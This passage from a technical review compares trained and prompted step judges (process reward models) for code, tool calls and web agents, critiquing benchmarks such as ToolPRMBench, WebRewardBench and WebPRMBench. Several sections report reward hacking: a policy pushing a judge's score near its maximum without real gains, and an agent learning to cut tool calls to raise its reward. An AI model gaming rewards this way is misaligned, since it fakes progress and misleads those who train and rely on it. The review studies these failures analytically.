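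Zhang, Liao and colleagues think the judges did badly because their training fitted them too closely to mathematical derivations. That may be right, but there could be a simpler cause. The first two rewards depend on the correct answer or a reference solution, and the judges received neither. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't include a judge trained on code or a general model prompted without the answer, either of which might have done just as badly.

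The checkpoint reward is a kind of prompted judge. According to the technical appendix, Qwen3-4B reads each attempt alongside the reference solution's intermediate results and decides how far the attempt got, although the paper presents the reward as needing no outside reward model. This small general model gave a much better reward than two larger math-trained judges, but it had access to the reference solution, so the result doesn't show that prompted judges transfer better.

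### Why selection and training can disagree

Chen and colleagues appear to have found good transfer, and Zhang, Liao and colleagues poor transfer. However, one judge had 72 billion parameters and the other seven billion, and the tasks also differed, since the story questions don't involve writing a program. The same judge could also do well at selection but badly as a reward.

Suppose all eight attempts at a question are wrong, and the judge gives one of them 0.6 and the other seven 0.2. In best-of-8, this mistake doesn't affect the result, because any choice would be wrong. The training method used in *The Imitation Game* compares each attempt's score with the group's average, here 0.25. The overrated attempt is 0.35 above the average, so training makes the model more likely to produce that kind of wrong answer. With a reward based on the final answer, all eight attempts would get 0, and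 training would favor none of them.

Training also changes what the judge has to score. A model rewarded for high scores from the judge can learn to exploit any weakness in it, whereas the candidates in selection come from a model that has never received that reward. When Fan, Zhang and colleagues simply added their judge's score to the reward for passing tests, the judge's score rose to nearly its maximum of 1.0 within 50 training steps, while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. Their judge was trained on code, so mathematical training can't explain this failure.

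In *The Imitation Game*, the model marked the boundaries between its own steps, so it could in principle have raised the lowest score the PRM800K judge gave to any step by merging steps. The paper doesn't report whether this happened.

### Judges trained on code

*ReCode* prevents the judge's score from replacing correctness. Its judge learned from pairs of reasoning processes, one of which a language model had deliberately improved or damaged, and it gives the whole process a single score. During training, that score counts only if the program passes every test:

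reward = format + outcome + (judge's score, if outcome = 1)

Here format and outcome are each 0 or 1. In the example with eight wrong attempts, the judge's scores would have no effect. Training with this rule raised a 7B code model's average over several programming benchmarks from 50.4 to 58.5. With only the tests and the format reward, the average reached 54.9.

The same judge, trained only on code, then served as a reward for mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.5 on three benchmarks with the judge and 48.0 without it. Much of the difference comes from AIME 2024, where the gap is two problems out of 30, and the two versions tied on MATH-500. Still, a judge trained on another subject seems to have helped, or at least done no harm, when it only ranked answers already known to be right. The poor results in *The Imitation Game* may therefore be due as much to how the training used the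 judges' scores as to the judges' training in mathematics. Repeating that experiment with the same two judges, but counting their scores only for right answers, would test this.

*ReCode* has no math-trained step judge among its baselines, so the comparison by Chen and colleagues remains the most direct one between training judges on math and training them on code. Work on code-specific judges has mostly had other aims. For example, *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (2024) trained a PRM on automatically collected labels to study its use as a training reward.

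Unlike work in most written subjects, code can also be checked by running it. In *Reasoning Through Execution* (2024), a language model that reasoned about the results of running its programs did substantially better than trained PRMs that scored individual lines, with the same number of model calls. Any step judge for code should be compared with this method wherever tests are available, but Chen and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

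A judge can still improve training that already uses tests. Fan, Zhang and colleagues compared their method, *ReCode*, with a reward that depends on whether a program passes every test, fails a test, crashes or doesn't compile. After 400 training steps, the average score on LiveCodeBench was 24.1 with that reward, 25.3 with *ReCode* and 27.1 with both.

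## Tool calls

A tool call is a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as a calendar tool with a date and a title. A call can be wrong even when every value in it is accurate, because the agent may have picked the wrong tool, left out an input or skipped a required earlier step. Li and colleagues built ToolPRMBench to test whether judges notice such mistakes, and included three judges they list as trained for mathematics.

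### Where the wrong calls come from

The 984 cases come from four existing tests of tool use: GTA, ToolTalk, BFCL and ToolSandbox. Li and colleagues collected the wrong actions in two ways. In offline sampling, a model follows the reference solution up to some step and then proposes its own next action. If that action uses a different tool or different key inputs, it becomes the wrong option and the reference action becomes the right one. In online sampling, which they added for BFCL and ToolSandbox, an agent attempts the whole task alone. When it fails, a language model that can see the reference solution finds the first wrong step and writes a corrected version.

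Offline sampling may label a good action as wrong because a task can have several valid solutions, and in online sampling the annotating model may pick the wrong step. To catch these errors, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 voted on whether the "right" action was strictly better. The researchers kept the cases with three votes in favor, dropped those with none and had people check some of the rest. In a random sample of 100 verified cases, people agreed with the models on 96.

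In one BFCL case, the user asks the agent to find files with "test" in their names, then to copy the images and text files it found into a folder called backup_tests. In this simulated file system, the copy tool, `cp`, works only on names inside the current folder, so the right action is to change folders first with `cd`. The wrong action calls `cp` with file paths.

Neither action contains a false statement, so checking facts gives a judge no basis for preferring either. A judge that looks for visible progress will probably choose the wrong action, because it looks closer to what the user wanted, while the right one copies nothing. General computing knowledge can also mislead a judge, because the real Unix `cp` command accepts file paths.

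### The averages

The table shows how often each judge picked the right action. Guessing scores 50% on average. WebShepherd-8B is a judge trained for web pages. The last three judges are the researchers' own ToolPRM models, all built on Qwen3-4B. (They are unrelated to *ToolPRM* (2025), a model that scores the parts of a single call while a language model is writing it.)

| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
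|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 66.1 | 68.6 | 35.2 | 45.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, prompted | 65.3 | 70.1 | 43.2 | 36.0 | 53.6 |
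| WebShepherd-8B | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| "Qwen2.5-Math-7B" | 29.7 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
| Llemma-7b-prm | 41.5 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| ToolPRM, verdict only | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM, written reasoning | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| ToolPRM, reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

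Li and colleagues conclude that judges trained for mathematics or web navigation do not transfer directly to tool use. The averages support this, since the three math-trained judges score between 50.8 and 52.8. But small general models hardly do better when prompted as judges. Qwen3-8B scores 53.7, less than a point above the best math-trained judge, and Qwen3-4B scores slightly below 50. Among the prompted models, only Qwen3-14B and the three commercial ones have a clear lead. Size alone doesn't explain that lead, because Llama-3-70B does no better than Qwen3-8B.

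In the table, prompted Qwen3-14B beats the verdict-only ToolPRM judge by six points and nearly ties with the one that writes out its reasoning. This contradicts the researchers' claim that even the largest open models fall well short of the ToolPRM judges.

The paper doesn't describe exactly how the math-trained judges were used in this test. A classifier judge scores one step at a time, but the test requires a choice between two actions. The obvious method is to score each action separately and choose the one with the higher score, but all the paper's evaluation prompts show both actions together. If the classifier judges received such a prompt, their scores mean very little. If they scored the actions separately, the prompted judges had an advantage, because seeing `cd` next to `cp` is a strong hint to check whether the folder matters.

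A second problem is that "Qwen2.5-Math-7B" is the name of an ordinary language model, and the paper cites the report on that family of models. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained is called Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The paper lists the entry under PRMs, so the name may just have been shortened. If the researchers did test the language model, that row isn't evidence about math-trained judges.

The test also can't show whether a judge is too lenient, because a judge that approves nearly every action can still do well when it has to reject one of two. In AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues found that prompted models lean toward labeling steps as correct.

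### Results by tool set

Small prompted judges do better than math-trained judges on some tool sets and worse on others. On GTA and ToolTalk, prompted Qwen3-8B averages 67% and the three math-trained judges average 50%. On BFCL and ToolSandbox, Qwen3-8B averages 40% and the math-trained judges average 53%.

The overall average gives all four sets equal weight, although ToolSandbox has 429 cases and ToolTalk has 86. Weighting by the number of cases would change the order, putting Qwen3-8B at about 46%, below all three math-trained judges. (The paper's counts for the four sets add up to 987, three more than the stated total.)

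The math-trained judges score near chance on average, but well above or below it on individual tool sets. On GTA's 118 cases, a guesser would usually score between 41% and 59%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 29.7%. The same judge scored 69.4% on ToolTalk, where Math-Shepherd scored 33.6%. These judges must be responding to a difference between the right and wrong actions, but it leads them to prefer the right action in some tool sets and the wrong one in others.

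The wording of the actions may be part of the cause. In offline cases, the right action comes from the benchmark's reference solution and the wrong one from a model. In online cases, a language model wrote both, but the right one is a correction by an annotator model that had access to the solution. Right and wrong actions may therefore differ in length or style, and a judge could choose between them on that basis rather than on whether the call is correct. Li and colleagues don't test this. They could compare each judge's choices with a rule that always picks the longer action.

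### Why strong models fail on BFCL

All ten prompted general models scored below 50% on BFCL. The three commercial models scored 41% to 46%, compared with 70% to 93% on the other sets. Qwen3-4B scored 30.1%, so always choosing the action it rejected would give 69.9%, far above GPT-5's score.

The result is stranger because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 helped select the cases. The vote removed cases in which they disagreed with the label, which should give them an advantage and may have raised their scores on the other three sets. On BFCL, however, GPT-5 chose the wrong action in 56% of cases. If it judged these cases the same way during selection, it voted against more than half of the BFCL cases that were kept. The paper doesn't report how each model voted.

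One possible explanation is that BFCL's tools don't work as a general model expects, as with `cp`. This fits the results of the ToolPRM judge trained by reinforcement learning. Its training included 243 BFCL cases, and it scored 86.4% on BFCL cases it hadn't seen, so the labels follow some pattern that a judge can learn from a few hundred examples. However, labels that were wrong in a consistent way would produce the same result. Having people answer the BFCL cases without seeing the labels would help show which explanation is right.

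BFCL also determines which judge comes first overall. Without it, the ToolPRM judge trained by reinforcement learning averages 76.0, while the three commercial models average 84 to 85. The claim that a four-billion-parameter judge outperforms GPT-5 therefore depends on BFCL, where GPT-5's result is hardest to explain.

Another comparison on BFCL also favors small trained judges. *ToolRM* (2025) built a harder test from the benchmark, using wrong calls by seven strong models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reports that judges trained from four- and eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 models did much better on this test than leading general models. Both tests come from BFCL, so this is weak evidence that small trained judges would also outperform general models elsewhere.

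### Four versions of one model on new tools

The most informative comparison in ToolPRMBench uses only GTA and ToolTalk. The researchers trained the three ToolPRM judges on 542 cases from BFCL and ToolSandbox, so the tools in GTA and ToolTalk were new to them. All three judges started from Qwen3-4B, which the researchers also tested with only a prompt, so the trained and prompted judges have the same base model and size.

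Both judges learned through supervised training. The verdict-only judge learned to name the right action without an explanation. The second judge learned to reproduce a short explanation of each case, written by GPT-5-mini, before giving its verdict.

The third judge started from a version with supervised training and then went through reinforcement learning. It made eight attempts at each case and received a reward of 1 for each right verdict and 0 for each wrong one. As in *The Imitation Game*, the training compared each attempt's reward with the average for all eight, so the judge learned only from cases on which its verdicts differed.

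| Version of Qwen3-4B | GTA | ToolTalk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 63.5 | 66.2 | 64.9 |
| Supervised, verdict only | 38.1 | 65.1 | 51.6 |
| Supervised, written reasoning | 55.1 | 56.9 | 56.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 73.3 | 79.0 |

Supervised training on one group of tools made the model worse at judging another. The verdict-only judge lost 13 points, and all but about one case of that loss was on GTA. Some of the loss may come from the judge not writing out its reasoning, which the untrained model is prompted to do. The second judge writes out its reasoning and still lost nine points, or roughly 18 of 204 cases, so chance could account for some of its loss.

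Reinforcement learning produced a gain of 14 points over the prompted model, or about 31 more right answers, 25 of them on GTA. The other six, on ToolTalk, could easily be luck.

Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a judge rely less on accidental patterns in its training cases. This is plausible because a supervised judge is trained to imitate every label or explanation it receives, whereas one trained by reinforcement learning can keep its own way of reasoning and change it only where its verdicts vary. However, they didn't test this explanation, and the third judge also had more training in total. They also report no repeated training runs, which matters with only 542 cases.

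A larger model can do about as well without this training. With prompting alone, Qwen3-14B averages 77.4 on the same two sets, and the commercial models average 85 to 92, although two of them had voted on the cases. A team that can afford to run a larger model may therefore gain little from training a small judge to handle tools outside its training data.

None of the four versions had step labels from mathematics, so the comparison doesn't measure transfer from mathematics to tools. But changing from supervised training on written reasoning to reinforcement learning raised accuracy on new tools by 23 points, more than the 18-point gap between prompted Qwen3-8B and the math-trained judges on these sets. The math-trained judges' weakness could therefore come as much from the training method as from the subject. Training copies of Qwen3-4B on PRM800K by each method and testing them on these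 tools would show which matters more.

Models trained without reinforcement learning can also work on new tools. In another paper titled *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) trained ORMs for whole sequences of tool calls, using synthetic pairs of better and worse calls. They report that these models beat other reward models and prompted judges on seven benchmarks outside the training data. Such training may have failed in ToolPRMBench only because the 542 cases there were too few and too alike.

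Li and colleagues added synthetic training cases by having a model insert errors into correct runs from GTA and ToolTalk, then trained the verdict-only and reinforcement-learning judges on them. On ToolTalk, the verdict-only judge got slightly worse and the reinforcement-learning judge barely improved. On GTA, they report relative gains of more than 22% for both. A gain of that size from the 84.7% in the main results would put the reinforcement-learning judge above 100%, so they must have measured it from a different starting point.

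### When a judge makes search worse

Li and colleagues tested whether a judge's skill at choosing between two prepared actions predicts how well it works in practice. They used several judges to guide best-of-8 search on GTA and BFCL. Judges that did well on ToolPRMBench produced larger gains. Those that scored below 50% often made the results worse than using no judge.

With two candidates, one right and one wrong, choosing at random succeeds half the time. A judge that picks the right one in 30% of cases lowers the success rate to 30%, and running it takes extra compute. The math-trained judges' uneven scores are therefore a practical problem. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B behaves in search as it does in the benchmark, it would help on ToolTalk and do harm on GTA, but its average of 50.8 doesn't show either effect.

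The search results also suggest that ToolPRMBench's labels for BFCL reflect what succeeds in BFCL's own environment, including its unusual rules. Success in the search depends on completing BFCL tasks, not on matching those labels. If the labels were mostly wrong, a judge that agreed with them should have chosen worse candidates, but agreement with the labels correlated positively with success. This correlation also implies that a prompted GPT-5 could make an agent worse on BFCL, which the paper doesn't discuss.

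However, the two tests agree partly because they share their tasks and reference solutions. The paper also doesn't explain how the ToolPRM judges ranked eight candidates. They can only compare two actions at a time, so they may have needed something like a knockout tournament. For the same reason, they can't flag a single bad call in a finished run or give it a reward without further work.

### Rewarding an agent for its tool calls

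Using a judge's scores as training rewards causes problems even when the judge was trained on tool calls. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier judge, called a tool-call reward model (TRM), on tool calls. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for a nobleman's paternal grandfather. The agent first searches for the nobleman's father, finds him, and then gives the father's name as the final answer. A reward based only on that answer penalizes the good search along with the wrong conclusion.

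DeepSeek-R1 produced the labels from complete runs, assessing whether each call was necessary for progress and whether it was well made, with a clear search query or working code. A call counted as good only if it met both criteria. In a check of 100 runs, people agreed with 89% of the labels for each criterion. The main judge has three billion parameters and was trained on 10,000 labeled runs of an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. It scores each call after receiving the tool's response.

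This judge was trained on questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and it transferred well to 2WikiMultiHopQA, a new set of questions that used the same tool. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when the judge chose among five attempts.

| Questions | One attempt | Majority vote | TRM's choice | At least one of five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 24.5 | 25.3 | 32.9 | 37.5 |
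| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 11.7 | 10.6 | 17.7 | 20.3 |

The judge achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain on both sets. Moving from one set to the other is a much smaller shift than moving to new tools, since both consist of questions that require several Wikipedia searches. The judge also scores the final answer and multiplies that score with the scores for the calls, so it works partly as an ORM. A seven-billion-parameter version did worse than the three-billion one on both sets, which Ma and colleagues attribute to overfitting on 10,000 runs.

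The scores caused a problem when Ma and colleagues used them in reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question. Later calls tend to get lower scores because early mistakes affect everything after them, so the agent learned to make fewer calls. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task.

Suppose three attempts each make two calls, which score 0.9 and 0.7. The first attempt stops there, and the other two make a third call, which scores 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other. The average over all eight calls is 0.725. Both third calls score well below that, so training discourages both. The attempt that stopped early gets only a small penalty for its second call, which is just below the average. The agent can therefore learn to stop after two calls even when a third would find the answer.

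The solution was to compare third calls only with other third calls. Their average in the example is 0.5, so training would encourage the call with 0.6 and discourage the one with 0.4. With this change, the agent made 2.72 calls per question instead of 2.36. The caption for these counts names a training method that doesn't compare attempts in groups, which is probably a mistake. In a separate comparison, average accuracy rose from 41.2% to 42.5%.

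In eight comparisons on search questions and on mathematics with a programming tool, adding TRM scores to the reward for the final answer raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points. However, the scores needed a very small weight. In one experiment, a weight of 0.05 raised accuracy from 32.8% to 34.9%, but a weight of 0.3 lowered it to 30.6%, even though the judge was trained for exactly this task.

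### What counts as a good call

Ma and colleagues also varied the definition of a good call while training the same three-billion-parameter agent. Their comparison comes closest to testing the different definitions of a good step on real tool use. Accuracy is averaged over seven question sets.

| Reward for each call, in addition to the final answer | Accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
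| None | 32.8 | not reported |
| Well made | 31.1 | 3.96 |
| Necessary | 32.3 | 2.82 |
| Can still lead to the right answer | 31.9 | not reported |
| Necessary and well made | 34.9 | 2.75 |

The fourth row uses an existing method that labels calls much as rollout labels do. Only the combined definition did better than rewarding the final answer alone. The lower scores in the three rows before the combined definition are due in large part to Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Without Bamboogle, the first four rows are within half a point of each other, and the combined definition is still 2.4 points ahead of the next best.

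When the reward covered only how well the agent made each call, the agent searched almost four times per question, out of a maximum of five. A needless search with a clear query earns full marks under that reward. Ma and colleagues think the extra results added noise that led the agent to wrong answers.

PRM800K's labels measure whether a step is well made more than whether it is necessary, at least when neutral steps count as good. A math-trained judge might therefore reward an agent for unnecessary tool calls, even if the judge understood tool calls perfectly. This is still a prediction, because Ma and colleagues didn't include a math-trained judge in their experiments.

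## Web pages and other open-ended actions

An agent that calls tools picks from a short list, while an agent on a web page can click any of dozens of links, buttons and text boxes, and several of those clicks may be equally good. Some step judges built for web pages work on sites they weren't trained on, but they were trained on web actions. A search of the research literature found no study in which a math-trained judge scores web or computer actions.

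### What the judge sees

A web judge usually receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier actions, the current page and a proposed next action. The page comes as a screenshot, a text listing of its elements (an accessibility tree), or both. The proposed action may be as short as "click 423", so the judge has to look up element 423 to learn what the click would do.

The judge often has to choose an action before anyone knows its result. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, point out that a language model can write eight solutions to a mathematical problem and let a judge pick one, but an agent that tries eight times to book a flight may end up with eight nonrefundable tickets. The judge therefore has to choose between single actions rather than complete attempts.

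Other researchers have tried to give the judge better evidence. *GUI-PRA* (2025) has the judge investigate before scoring an action on a screen. *PRInTS* (2025) trains a judge of information-seeking agents to score the steps and summarize the growing record.

### Why the labels are uncertain

Labels for web actions usually come from human expert demonstrations, so an action that works can be labeled wrong just because it differs from the expert's. For example, either way works if an expert searches for a Sony camera by clicking the search box and then typing, while an agent types "Sony Camera" into the box directly, but the agent's action can still be labeled wrong.

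Kim and colleagues use rules to remove such cases from their training data, but concede that the rules can't guarantee correct labels. Even a few labeling mistakes matter when a test offers one right action and four wrong ones. If 5% of the "wrong" actions were acceptable, 19% of the cases (1 − 0.95⁴) would contain at least one.

Nobody can reset a live website at will to collect rollout labels, so in *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a strong model compare each pair of actions five times. They discarded a pair only if the model disagreed with the label every time, which removed 179 of 10,000 pairs. But if two actions are equally good and the model picks between them at random, it will disagree all five times only one time in 32. Nearly all such pairs would survive, so the 98% pass rate is weak evidence that the labels are right.

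### Web-Shepherd's checklist

Web-Shepherd, the judge that Kim and colleagues trained, first turns the user's request into a checklist of subgoals. The items are deliberately coarse, such as "filter the results", so that different routes to the same goal can all earn credit. For each proposed action, the judge then writes feedback and decides whether each item is done ("Yes"), under way ("In Progress") or not done ("No"). With L items on the checklist, the score is

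score = (1/L) Σ [P("Yes") + 0.5 × P("In Progress")]

averaged over several written responses.

Suppose the task is to find the cheapest Sony headphones with at least four stars, and the agent has just searched for Sony headphones. The table uses invented scores for two possible next clicks. For the second item, the first click might get a probability of 0.30 for "Yes" and 0.60 for "In Progress". "In Progress" counts for half, so the score is 0.30 + (0.5 × 0.60) = 0.60.

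| Checklist item | Click "4 stars and up" | Click the first product |
|---|---|---|
| Search for Sony headphones | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Keep only products with four stars or more | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Find the lowest price | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Report the product | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.30 |

Both clicks get the same credit for the search, so the difference between them reflects what each would add. This is close to defining a good step as one that makes progress, and it has similar weaknesses. Closing a cookie notice completes no item on the list, even if the agent must close it to use the page. The list also doesn't penalize completing an item by breaking a rule, unless the rule is itself an item.

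Kim and colleagues found related errors. Web-Shepherd gave a low score to scrolling that would have revealed the needed information, and sometimes misread the effect of earlier actions. Its checklist also included steps the site didn't support, such as using a filter that didn't exist.

Web-Shepherd's training data came from 851 tasks that people wrote and carried out on 50 websites. It contains 9,473 expert actions and 30,960 rejected ones, which several language models proposed. Web-Shepherd writes feedback before scoring, so it is a reasoning judge. Kim and colleagues also trained a 3B version on the same data to score the expert's action above the rejected ones without writing a verdict. This version did worse, particularly on WebArena, a set of simulated sites outside the training data. The result is consistent with the earlier evidence that writing out a check helps most on unfamiliar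 material.

### WebRewardBench

Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench to test web judges, using 776 steps from 220 tasks. Each step has one right action and four wrong ones, and the judge must score the right one highest, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Three of the benchmark's four parts come from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, and cover new tasks, new websites and new domains (kinds of site). The fourth comes from WebArena. All the judges in the table received the page as text, along with a reference checklist.

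| Judge | New tasks | New websites | New domains | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 40.1 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 46.5 | 52.0 | 51.3 | 53.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 41.6 | 34.5 | 40.3 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, prompted | 35.2 | 40.5 | 32.9 | 30.4 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3B | 80.3 | 79.7 | 79.1 | 85.5 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 85.9 | 95.7 |

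Web-Shepherd outperforms the prompted models by a wide margin, including on sites outside its training data. However, none of those models is known to be the same size as Web-Shepherd. The open one has 72 billion parameters, and the others are commercial models of undisclosed size. The table doesn't include a prompted version of Web-Shepherd's base model, so it's unclear how much of the lead comes from training.

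Kim and colleagues also report a more striking comparison, based on the share of WebArena tasks in which the judge is right at every step. Web-Shepherd scores 85% and GPT-4o-mini 5%, but GPT-4o-mini had no checklist in that comparison, and with one it reaches 15%. The WebArena part has only 69 steps, apparently from 20 tasks, so 85% would be 17 tasks, 5% one task and 15% three.

Web-Shepherd also helped agents complete tasks. On the 165 tasks of WebArena-lite, a GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 23.6% of the time alone and 34.5% of the time when the 8B Web-Shepherd judge picked each action from five candidates. When GPT-4o-mini was prompted to judge with a checklist instead, the success rate was 24.2%. The same prompted judge lowered a GPT-4o agent's success rate from 31.5% to 26.7%, while Web-Shepherd raised it to 39.4%.

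The benchmark may still overstate how well Web-Shepherd judges actions, because some of the same models, including GPT-4o-mini, proposed the wrong actions in both the training data and the test. A judge could learn what those models' mistakes look like and recognize them on any website. Results from a later benchmark give some reason to suspect this.

### WebArbiter's written principles

In *WebArbiter*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained another reasoning judge on the same collection of web actions. WebArbiter compares two actions at a time. It first writes principles suited to the task and the page, such as correctness or progress, then applies them to both actions and picks the better one.

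Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first learned to imitate explanations that OpenAI's o3 model wrote for 10,000 pairs of actions. It then went through reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

The researchers tested it on WebPRMBench, which has 1,150 steps, each with one right action and four wrong ones. The benchmark includes Mind2Web, WebArena, AssistantBench (open-ended tasks on real sites) and WorkArena (office tasks on an enterprise platform). A judge succeeds on a step if it prefers the right action to all four wrong ones. A judge that guessed would succeed on 6% of steps if it made four separate comparisons, or 20% if it scored each action, as Web-Shepherd does.

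| Judge | Mind2Web (707 steps) | WebArena (201) | AssistantBench (30) | WorkArena (212) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 62.4 | 71.6 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3-70B, prompted | 49.4 | 50.8 | 70.0 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 39.2 | 42.8 | 53.3 | 35.8 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 73.7 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| WebArbiter, 7B | 89.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 |

Web-Shepherd's score on WebArena is 43.9, less than half of the 95.7 it got in its makers' own test, and on WorkArena it is close to guessing. The steps and wrong actions are different, so some change was likely, but a drop of more than 50 points suggests that its first result depended heavily on how the test was made. (It also scored near chance on tool calls, which are further from its training.)

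WebArbiter's advantage over GPT-5 is mostly on Mind2Web, the source of WebArbiter's training data. Zhang, Tang and colleagues report an average lead of 9.1 points, but on the other three test sets combined, WebArbiter gets about eight more cases right out of 443. That difference is too small to show that it is better on unfamiliar sites, although matching GPT-5 with a seven-billion-parameter model is still impressive.

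The comparison with prompted Qwen2.5-7B is fairer because both judges have the same base model. Outside Mind2Web, training raised the number of cases judged correctly from about 178 to 308, which is strong evidence that training a judge on web actions can help on new sites. A newer base model also helps. The project page for *WebArbiter* (2026) lists an average score of 72.6 for a version built on Qwen3-4B, only two points below the 7B version.

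### When training on web actions makes a judge worse

Some kinds of training did not transfer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways on the same collection, and some of the resulting models improved greatly on Mind2Web but scored below the untrained model on other tests.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 39.2 | 42.8 | 53.3 | 35.8 |
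| Supervised, verdict only | 60.9 | 52.7 | 56.7 | 52.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | 35.8 | 33.6 | 37.9 |
| Explanations without principles, then reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 44.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with principles | 88.0 | 46.3 | 48.9 | 51.8 |
| Explanations with principles (10,000 pairs) | 63.4 | 61.8 | 60.2 | 55.6 |
| Explanations with principles, then reinforcement learning (WebArbiter) | 89.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 |

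The version with the best Mind2Web score, 94.3, is worse than the untrained model on WebArena and AssistantBench. (Some of the AssistantBench scores don't correspond to a whole number of its 30 cases, so they may be averages over several runs.)

These results also differ from those in ToolPRMBench, where reinforcement learning helped a judge with new tools and supervised training hurt it. Here, supervised training on verdicts alone helped on all three outside sets, while reinforcement learning alone hurt on two of them. The amount of data may matter more than the training method, since the ToolPRM judges learned from only 542 cases, against tens of thousands of pairs here.

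New websites alone probably don't explain the failures. In the benchmark, 565 of the 707 Mind2Web steps are labeled as coming from new websites or domains, and the judges still did very well there. The judges may instead have learned something specific to how the Mind2Web cases were made, such as the page format or the kind of wrong action.

Peng and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility. Only 24% of WebArbiter's training pairs had two actions of the same type that both referred to elements on the page. In many of the others, the wrong action referred to an element that didn't exist, or was typing where a click was needed. A judge can reject such actions without understanding the task. The explanations attached to the actions may also reveal which action is correct, because when Kim and colleagues built the collection, a model wrote the explanation for each expert action after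 seeing the page that followed.

Peng and colleagues made harder pairs from the same demonstrations. For example, when the task concerns the 2021 film *Dune*, the wrong action is to click the link for the 1984 version. The share of pairs with two real elements and matching action types rose to 75%. With about 10,000 pairs in each training set, judges built on six base models did better on average on WebPRMBench when trained on the harder pairs. Harder wrong actions can therefore improve a judge without new demonstrations.

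WebArbiter's results with agents are less open to this objection, because success there depends on completing the task. On WebArena-lite, it raised a GPT-4o-mini agent's average success rate from 23.5% without a judge to 40.5%, compared with 34.3% for Web-Shepherd. Zhang, Tang and colleagues took the Web-Shepherd and no-judge figures from the earlier paper. The percentages imply that they tested WebArbiter on 155 tasks instead of 165, but the ten missing tasks could account for only about two points of the difference.

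### Three judges on nine agent tasks

Few comparisons of trained and prompted judges use the same base model on a wide range of agent tasks. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, comparing three kinds of judge:

- **Explicit:** a classifier judge trained to predict the eventual reward from each point in a run, which is close to what Xi and colleagues call promise. A tree search estimated the rewards by trying many continuations.
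- **Implicit:** a model trained only on the final results of complete runs. Its score for an action is β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), which is high if training made action a more likely in situation s. Here π and π_ref are the model's probabilities after and before training, and β is a scaling constant.
- **Prompted:** the same general model, told to select the best run.

The trained judges learned from shopping tasks in an online store (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld) and science experiments (SciWorld). They were not trained on the other six tasks. Each judge chose among five complete runs by an untrained Llama-3-8B agent. Most scores measure how much of the task the chosen run completed, on a 100-point scale.

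| Task | One run, no judge | Explicit | Implicit | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (in training) | 57.8 | 62.4 | 60.5 | 55.6 |
| ALFWorld (in training) | 51.1 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 59.0 |
| SciWorld (in training) | 48.5 | 50.1 | 35.4 | 29.3 |
| BabyAI | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Jericho (text games) | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| PDDL planning games | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
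| Tool queries | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| Tool operations | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 |

The explicit judge beats the prompted one by an average of 12 points on the three training tasks and 7 points on the six new ones, so a good part of its advantage carried over. The implicit judge averages slightly below the prompted judge on the new tasks. How a judge is trained can therefore determine whether a specialist outperforms a general model of the same size.

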